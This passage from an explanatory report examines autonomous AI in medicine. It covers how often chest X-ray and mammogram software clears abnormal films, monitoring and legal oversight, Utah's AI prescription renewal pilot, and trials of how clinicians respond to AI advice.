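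This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because its high sensitivity came from leaving 309 of the 429 normal films (72%) uncleared. A radiologist who treated that share of normal films as suspicious would also miss very few abnormalities. In addition, the reference standard counted minor abnormalities, some of which the radiologists may have seen and deliberately left out of their reports.

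The software also would not have prevented most of the radiologists' 299 misses, because nearly all of those films would still have gone to a radiologist. It cleared only 130 films, 120 of them normal. Radiologists would have read 8.5% fewer films, and the hospitals would have lost at most ten findings, one of them critical. The loss could be smaller, since the radiologists may have missed some of those ten themselves.

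*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a second study by the same group, compared commercial software with radiologists' reports at equal sensitivity. The researchers took films from 1,961 patients and set the software to miss exactly as many abnormal films as the reports had, 158 of 1,231. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report.

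| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

A finding counted as critical if the grader would have called the referring doctor immediately, checked whether someone had already dealt with it, or stated in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging. An insignificant finding belonged in the report but needed no action. Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant.

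In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists missed fewer critical findings because, unlike the AI, they considered the patient's clinical situation. Radiologists may also leave out trivial findings deliberately. The software could not separate trivial findings from important ones, because its score measured only how likely a film was to contain something remarkable.

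Plesner concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist if nobody is going to check its normal reports. In this study, it had no more critical misses than the reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. The published percentages also show how the cost of clearing more films rises:

- At 99.9% sensitivity, it cleared 179 of the 730 unremarkable films and missed about one abnormal film.
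- At 99.0%, it cleared 344 and missed about 12.
- At 98.0%, it cleared 385 and missed about 25.

With the first reduction in sensitivity, the system clears 15 more unremarkable films for each additional miss, but with the second it clears only three or four more. One of the films it missed at 98.0% sensitivity but not at 99.0% showed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and referred the patient for a CT scan. Leiden is now studying whether to lower ChestLink's sensitivity slightly so that it clears more films.

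Larger studies of ChestLink also found few serious misses. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes UK research in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 films. Clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 of the films it classed as normal, and 15 of those disagreements were clinically significant. In a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care films, Oxipit's percentages imply that ChestLink cleared about 1,700 normal films and missed about ten abnormal ones, none critical.

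The UK study used the clinicians' reports as its reference standard, so it could not count abnormalities that both they and ChestLink missed.

Radiologists also miss abnormalities on X-rays they report as normal. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used software to recheck 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. Radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, 25 of which were lung nodules. The real number was probably higher, because the study could find only misses that the software flagged. A fair assessment of autonomous reporting has to compare it with this level of human error, because hospitals do not usually have a second person check a normal chest X-ray report.

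### When one miss per thousand is a bad result

Makers and hospitals often describe safety by the share of cleared films that turn out to be abnormal, which can be very misleading when disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. The table uses the review's counts for four of those studies.

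| Setting | Films cleared | Abnormal films among them | Misses per 1,000 cleared | Share of all abnormal films missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive check-ups, Moscow | 315,491 | 290 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| Several sites, India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 130 | 10 | 77 | 0.9% |

The first three systems had similar rates of misses per 1,000 cleared films, but the Indian one missed a third of all abnormal films. Its rate was low because only three films in 1,000 were abnormal, so it looks as safe as the others by that measure alone.

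The Danish hospitals had by far the highest share of abnormal films among those cleared, even though their software caught 99% of abnormalities, because most of their patients had something wrong. A service therefore needs to know both what share of its cleared films are abnormal and what share of all disease is missed in them.

The Moscow figures need particular caution because they include no false alarms among the 260,058 films that the software passed to radiologists, which is not credible as a measure of accuracy. The study may have counted every one of those films as abnormal. If many were normal, there were fewer abnormal films in total, and the software missed more than 0.1% of them.

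Vasilev, who led both the Moscow study and the review, reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of all examinations. The rate was almost twice as high among the films the software cleared, where these errors occurred. The review concludes that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low, and only two of its 11 studies were prospective.

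### Why the software reports only confident normals

A normal report is much easier to automate than an abnormal one, because it doesn't have to describe a finding, its likely cause or what to do next. Leiden began working with Oxipit in 2018 on fully automated chest X-ray reports. Leiden found that the software could not adequately account for each patient's clinical situation, so the two moved to the simpler task of separating normal films from abnormal ones.

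Normal images also make up most of the work in screening. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so software that handles only some of the normal ones can save a lot of reading.

Delegation also cost less than full automation in the model by Ahsen and colleagues, because a radiologist's reading costs less than an unnecessary recall.

Under the same design, a radiologist sees every false alarm, usually within days. Nobody reviews the films the AI clears, so the only errors that escape review are missed cases.

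A missed lung tumour may be discovered only when the patient returns with symptoms a year later, perhaps at another hospital. A normal report could lengthen that delay if the doctor who receives it stops considering the lungs as the cause of a cough. Some misses will never be discovered, because the patient dies of something else or the abnormality never causes harm.

This also gives hospital staff a distorted impression of the software. Radiologists at a site using ChestLink would every day see normal films that it could have cleared, but they would rarely see the abnormal films it had cleared by mistake. They might reasonably conclude that it could clear more films, even if it were already missing too many abnormalities.

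### Monitoring results that nobody reads

The quickest way to monitor the software is to check for changes in how it behaves. Vara's system, ATMON, tracks each site's operating threshold, mammography machines, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. It is meant to catch faults like the outdated threshold that Kelly and colleagues found in England.

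Some of these signals reveal a change much sooner than others. If the software normally clears 55% of mammograms and begins to clear 65%, a few hundred scans would show it. The cancer detection rate is too slow to give an early warning. In the German study of Vara's software, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, so a site that screens 10,000 women a year would expect to find about 67. Chance would often move that number by eight or more. If the software began clearing five more cancers a year, the site couldn't distinguish the drop from ordinary variation.

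Tracking changes also can't reveal a weakness the software has had from the start. To find one, someone has to check the images the software cleared. Re-reading a random sample is the most direct method, but it takes a lot of work when misses are rare. If one cleared film in 1,000 contains a missed abnormality, a radiologist would have to re-read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

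A service could find more misses with the same effort by sampling more of the films the software only just cleared, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall miss rate. It should also mix these films with others and hide which ones the AI cleared. Otherwise the second reader may trust the AI's result, as clinicians with automation bias do.

Vasilev and colleagues describe a proposal in which two independent AI products read every film and clear it only if both classify it as normal. They project that this would still save 40.4% of costs, compared with 43.7% using one product, and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. That expectation is too optimistic, since two products can miss the same faint tumour, especially if their developers trained them on similar images.

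Re-reading finds only what a human can see in the image. To find other misses, a service has to link each cleared examination to the patient's later diagnoses. Breast screening programmes already do this when they count interval cancers. A hospital could do the same for chest X-rays by searching for patients diagnosed with lung cancer within a year or two of a cleared film. The results would arrive late, and, as with interval cancers, radiologists would have to review the films to see which tumours had been visible.

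Tuberculosis and eye screening programmes could measure missed disease within days or weeks. A tuberculosis programme could give a sputum test to a random sample of people whose X-rays scored below the threshold, and an eye programme could send a sample of patients with negative retinal results to a specialist.

Incident reports help people learn about serious individual cases, but they are a poor way to count errors, because someone first has to connect a new diagnosis with an old image and realise that no clinician had read it. Labelling the report to show this would help. Leiden plans to let patients see their own results, and notes that the records must show clearly which results came from AI and where a person was involved.

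Vara sells both the diagnostic software and the system that monitors it, so a screening programme would have good reason to do some of the re-reading itself and to keep control of the decision to return to human readers.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

A pilot in the US state of Utah shows how a regulator might withdraw human review in stages, though it concerns treatment rather than diagnosis. Software from Doctronic asks patients with chronic conditions about their health and decides whether to renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. It cannot start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

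The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

- In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon after the software issues it.
- In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

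Only the first phase counts as human review. A doctor in the second phase can correct an error, but perhaps only after the patient has collected the medicine.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the programme only after the launch. It argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

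TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises results from the first five months, which suggest what the doctors' review contributed. Out of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 65 or so cases, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. In the third phase, most of those prescriptions would go to the pharmacy without anyone asking for that information.

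The results do not show how many of the 65 patients would have come to harm. They may also miss some errors, because the doctors based their decisions on information the AI had collected. If a patient had not mentioned a new medicine and the AI had not asked about new medicines, the doctor could have agreed with an unsafe renewal.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's programme also included pilots with three other companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

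### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI in regulated medical devices as high-risk, and Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. It does not require a clinician to check every result. Vara argues that ATMON provides the required oversight because it monitors the system and can return a site to radiologists. But nobody using ATMON sees a woman's mammogram before her normal result goes out, so ATMON does not provide human review of that result.

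Regulators have not had to decide whether this is enough, because an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products covered by separate EU laws. Until then, autonomous diagnostic software in the EU has to meet the medical device rules, and both ChestLink and Vara hold certificates under them.

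A certificate allows a company to sell the software for autonomous use, but national rules can still require a doctor to validate its reports. In its account of Leiden, Oxipit attributes this requirement to both Dutch medical law and the AI Act. The Act's oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices, so the current requirement must come from Dutch law.

In the United States, software that analyses medical images needs FDA authorisation whether or not a clinician checks the output. The agency's January 2026 guidance on decision support did not change this. The guidance is more lenient towards software that offers only one recommendation, but it concerns software that falls outside device regulation. By law, such software cannot analyse images and must let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

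Utah instead waived its own requirements for Doctronic. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

US radiology societies have opposed autonomous reporting for years. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the RSNA told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous radiology AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Several of the studies described here have since provided better evidence on missed findings. However, little evidence has been published from sites where normal reports go out without a clinician's review, which is where surveillance would matter most.

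Requiring a human signature would not necessarily make these systems safer. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that adding a person to an automated process can create new problems, and that lawmakers often fail to specify what the person is there to do. A doctor who has only a few seconds for each film, or who sees only the information the AI has selected, is unlikely to catch a mistake. The signature in the Lithuanian clinic meets the reimbursement rule, but once a patient has gone home with a normal result, it protects the patient only if the radiologist looks at the film properly and someone calls the patient back.

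## How treatment decisions respond to AI results

A doctor who receives a diagnostic result must decide how much to believe it, and then whether disease is likely enough to justify a test or a treatment. If the result changes her estimate of that likelihood but the estimate stays on the same side of the treatment threshold, the treatment doesn't change. Doctors may also act on results that they say they distrust. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a poor guide to how doctors will treat patients.

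### Identical advice under two labels

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Every participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

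Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. The AI label lowered their ratings about half as much as an actual error did, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses, which depended heavily on whether the advice was right. In the two cases where the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both, as did 42% of the other doctors, whose ratings did not differ significantly by label.

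The radiologists' stated distrust therefore did not clearly protect them from wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings was too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what participants thought. No participants worked without advice, so the doctors might have made some of these errors anyway.

The same group repeated the experiment with only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). This time, physicians were somewhat more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, although the difference was not significant for radiologists or other doctors taken separately. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice more highly than human advice, but the detailed results show no significant difference. Unlike in the earlier experiment, radiologists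 did not rate AI advice lower than human advice.

Both experiments compare an AI's advice with a radiologist's. A hospital considering removing human review needs a different comparison, between an AI finding that nobody has checked and the same finding after a clinician has confirmed it. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Doctors would receive identical reports, half labeled as issued by the AI without review and half as confirmed by a radiologist. They would then choose whether to treat, test or wait. The researchers would also need to tell some of the doctors how often each kind of report is correct, since doctors should respond differently to the two if confirmed findings are right more often.

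### Adjusting poor advice in sepsis

Doctors choosing a treatment can often do more than accept or reject an AI's suggestion. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that recommends a combination of fluid and vasopressors.

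The AI searches past records for the 100 four-hour periods of care that most resemble the patient's current state. It calculates what share of the patients in those periods died after each of 12 treatment combinations and recommends the one with the lowest death rate. A combination can therefore look safe partly because doctors tended to give it to less ill patients.

Using the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that the AI's choices would have led to better outcomes overall than the original doctors' choices. The advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many body systems. The researchers built their experiment around these patients because doctors are most likely to want help with them.

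Researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult cases based on real patients, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five sepsis experts had already scored every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, which appeared on all but one of their cases.

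| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. After allowing for the number of comparisons, their nine-point lead over unaided decisions could be due to chance.

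The researchers calculated the 31.8% from the experts' scores and the physicians' unaided choices, since no group in the experiment had to follow the AI's recommendations. The figure rests on only six recommendations, one for each case, and the researchers chose those cases for their complexity, so it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone on ordinary patients.

Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, to find out how the physicians did so much better than the advice. If the AI recommends more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, and the physician gives the fluid but adds one vasopressor, her treatment is one step away from the recommendation.

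When the recommendation was good, physicians chose these neighbouring treatments in 21% of decisions, compared with 49% without AI. When it was poor, they chose them in 39%, compared with 26% without AI. On its own, the increase with poor recommendations could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was too large to be explained that way. The physicians were selectively adjusting the poorer recommendations.

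When the AI's advice was poor, a treatment one step from its recommendation was far more likely to be optimal than one further away. This depends on the kind of error the AI made. In these cases its poor recommendations evidently tended to be close to a good treatment, but a one-step change would not correct a recommendation that was badly wrong about both fluid and vasopressors.

The physicians also copied some poor advice. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in 27% of decisions when they could see its recommendation, compared with 8% when they could not. This increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

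Many studies of AI advice report an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that doctors follow. Here it would be 27%, which suggests that physicians ignored the AI almost three-quarters of the time. But the added vasopressor in the example would count as a rejection, even though the physician took half of the advice. The rate would also include the 8% of decisions in which physicians would have chosen the same treatment anyway. And it would not show whether the patient got a better treatment, which requires scoring each choice and comparing it with unaided decisions.

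Sivaraman and colleagues think that when physicians disagreed with a single recommendation, it prompted them to reconsider the case. There is little direct evidence for this. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. Several participants who saw options to consider complained that the suggestions conflicted. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had similar trouble with lists of diagnoses.

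### Advice to do more and advice to do less

Doctors may respond differently when an AI recommends treatment than when it recommends no treatment. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 420 US primary care physicians in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*. Each physician read about a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient for ADHD. The researchers then showed them a randomly chosen AI recommendation and asked for a final decision.

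The table shows how many physicians changed their decision. The counts are those implied by the published percentages and margins of error.

| First decision | Changed after AI advised treatment or referral | Changed after AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Against treatment or referral | 20 of 30 (67%) | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| For treatment or referral | 8 of 176 (5%) | 39 of 181 (22%) |

Some physicians changed their minds even when the AI agreed with them, so the 67% and 22% figures overstate its influence. With those changes subtracted, advice to treat shifted decisions by about 48 percentage points, and advice not to treat shifted them by about 17. The AI still had nearly three times as much influence when it recommended treatment.

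Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians feared liability if they declined a treatment the AI had explicitly recommended. Alternatively, those who first decided against treatment may have been less sure of themselves. They were a small minority, and nearly one in five switched even when the AI agreed with them. The vignettes had no correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether the changes were improvements.

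The physicians did not reliably report how the AI affected their decisions. Of the 30 it advised to treat against their first judgement, 20 changed their decision, but only eight said they would have decided differently without the AI. Of the 181 it advised against treating, 39 changed their decision, but 48 said the AI had made a difference. A hospital that asked its doctors how much an AI affected them could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect.

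Patients may also be more willing to follow advice to get more care. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. When a radiologist working alone found a probably harmless nodule and recommended another scan in six months, 63% chose to wait. The figure was the same when an AI agreed with the radiologist, but fell to 48% when the AI called the nodule suspicious and recommended another scan immediately.

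Disagreement alone did not cause the fall. When the radiologist wanted an immediate scan and the AI recommended waiting, 65% of participants followed the radiologist. If patients can see the AI alarms that their radiologist rejected, human review might therefore spare them fewer unnecessary tests than a study of radiologists' decisions suggests. But the participants were not real patients, and none received a result from an AI alone.

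### Treatment plans written with GPT-4

A model that is good at diagnosis may not be as good at fitting a plan to the patient. For a 2 cm nodule at the top of the lung, a doctor might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans if the patient has a short time to live.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, by Goh and colleagues, reports a trial in which 92 physicians worked through up to five written cases that revealed new information in stages. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2).

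GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians using it. In the diagnostic trial, it scored 16 points more than the physicians with access to it. The model may have less of an advantage when physicians have to weigh a patient's circumstances, but the evidence is weak because the score for GPT-4 alone comes from 25 answers, five for each case. Its true performance could have been anywhere from about seven points worse than the assisted physicians' to about nine points better.

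Graders gave credit for good suggestions but did not deduct points for bad ones, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time changed the benefit less.

In a separate analysis, reviewers judged harm to a patient highly likely in 4.2% of answers written with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those written without it, and moderately likely in 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively. There was no clear overall difference. The published harm figures do not cover GPT-4 alone, so the similar scores are not evidence that its unreviewed plans would be equally safe.

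### Follow-up tests after an AI reading

An AI finding on an X-ray often leads to another test before any treatment. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues contains some evidence on this, because its 227 radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Patel reanalysed those decisions in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*.

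When radiologists had the patient's history, their odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 6% higher if they also saw the AI's prediction. This average combines odds that were 12% lower when the AI's score was below the median and 56% higher when it was above. If radiologists would otherwise recommend either in 20% of readings, these changes would lower the rate to about 18% for low scores and raise it to about 28% for high ones.

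An AI can therefore change which patients get more tests while barely changing the total. The reanalysis does not report how many of the added recommendations are for people who have the disease, so it is unclear whether the change is an improvement. Radiologists with significant experience of AI had about half the odds of recommending follow-up. But they chose to gain that experience and may have differed from other radiologists in other ways.

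In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) expected an AI to reduce CT scans in emergency departments. In an online simulation, 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They said whether they thought each X-ray showed one, saw the AI's result and then said whether they would order a CT scan.

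Doctors wanted a CT in 8.1% of readings before seeing the AI's result and in 26.7% afterwards. Most of the increase was in patients who had a pneumothorax, where the share rose from 9.0% to 40.6%. In patients who did not, it rose from 7.1% to 12.8%. Doctors ended up requesting a CT in 62% of the subtle cases they had initially called normal.

Doctors moved towards a CT in 966 readings and away from one in only 105. The paper's title describes this as redirecting CT use, but the AI mostly added scans. Even so, 81% of participants said such software could reduce unnecessary CTs.

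Part of the increase may come from how the researchers asked the questions. Before seeing the AI's result, a doctor counted as wanting a CT only if she answered that she was unsure and would order one. A doctor who was confident that a pneumothorax was present counted as not wanting a CT, even if she would have ordered one. This may explain why CT requests rose by 28 points in the obvious cases, which doctors had already recognised 93% of the time.

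About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. Without them, the overall rate rose from 11.5% to 16.7%, but it did not rise significantly for patients without a pneumothorax.

Every AI result in the simulation was correct, and half the patients had a pneumothorax. If only 20 of 1,000 patients had one and doctors responded as they did in the full results, the AI would add about six scans among those 20 patients and 56 among the other 980, even if it made no mistakes. False alarms would add more. The results without the contradictory answers imply far fewer unnecessary scans, so it is very uncertain how many would accompany the extra detection.

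### Treatment decisions in working clinics

The experiments on written cases and old images could not measure patients' health. Studies in working clinics can, but those published so far have kept a clinician in charge of each decision, unlike the later phases planned for Utah's prescription pilot. The published studies therefore show how clinicians treat patients with an AI's advice, but not what would happen if the AI's output took effect without a clinician's decision.

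*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot called PreA, which wrote a report that gave a preliminary diagnosis and recommended tests and treatments. The specialists read the report for about 15 seconds on average. Consultations took 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 without it, but the researchers found no systematic difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans that the specialists recorded.

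The specialists may have used the reports to save time while still deciding for themselves. They may also have had little reason to change anything, because their notes agreed with PreA's diagnosis in two-thirds of cases and rarely contradicted it. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis, and gaps like these could hide some of the chatbot's influence.

In the trial's PreA-human group, a staff member showed patients how to use the chatbot but did not check its report, so the trial does not compare reviewed with unreviewed AI advice. It measured patients' experience of the consultation but not their health.

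Three studies come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, into its electronic records.

#### Harmful advice that reached the notes

In the first version of the AI tool studied in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), clinicians had to ask for advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from visits in 2024 in which clinicians had done so. The reviewers judged that the AI had made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, most often an inappropriate medicine. In 67 of these, the clinician appeared to have adopted the advice fully or in part.

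Clinicians responded less to the rest of the advice. They made no changes in 62% of all records, although the reviewers thought nearly all the recommendations followed local guidelines. In 118 records, the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, more than the 67 in which harmful advice got through. The reviewers found no patient who had suffered as a result, but there was no comparison group.

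#### Coaching clinicians to respond to alerts

Penda then redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

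During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The baseline is high partly because the reviewers counted wrong medicines and also problems such as missing advice to the patient.

In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. At first, clinicians who saw the red alerts left about as many problems unresolved as those who could not see them. In response, Penda coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% with AI but stayed near 40% without it.

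The same underlying model had a very different effect once clinicians responded to it. Coaching may not explain all of the difference, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month.

The reviewers worked from the written notes, so a clinician who gave the right advice but did not record it could count as having made an error. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

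The study also included a survey of patients' health eight days after the visit, but about 60% of patients did not respond. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### Treatment failure in a randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on patient outcomes. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited in response to Emanuel and colleagues. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

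An expert panel judged treatment plans to be better in the AI group, where the odds of an appropriate plan were about 1.7 times as high as in the group without AI. Treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups, affecting 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with AI, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group.

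Better plans may have helped patients little because clinicians often failed to follow the AI's most serious warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

Those totals mean that at least half of the partial responses were unjustified. In the sepsis experiment, physicians improved poor recommendations by following only part of them. In Kenya, most recommendations were good, so a clinician who followed only part of one was more likely to leave out something useful.

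The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If AI reduced treatment failure by 13%, as much as it reduced treatment errors in the earlier study, a trial would need roughly 85,000 patients to detect the change reliably, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without it.
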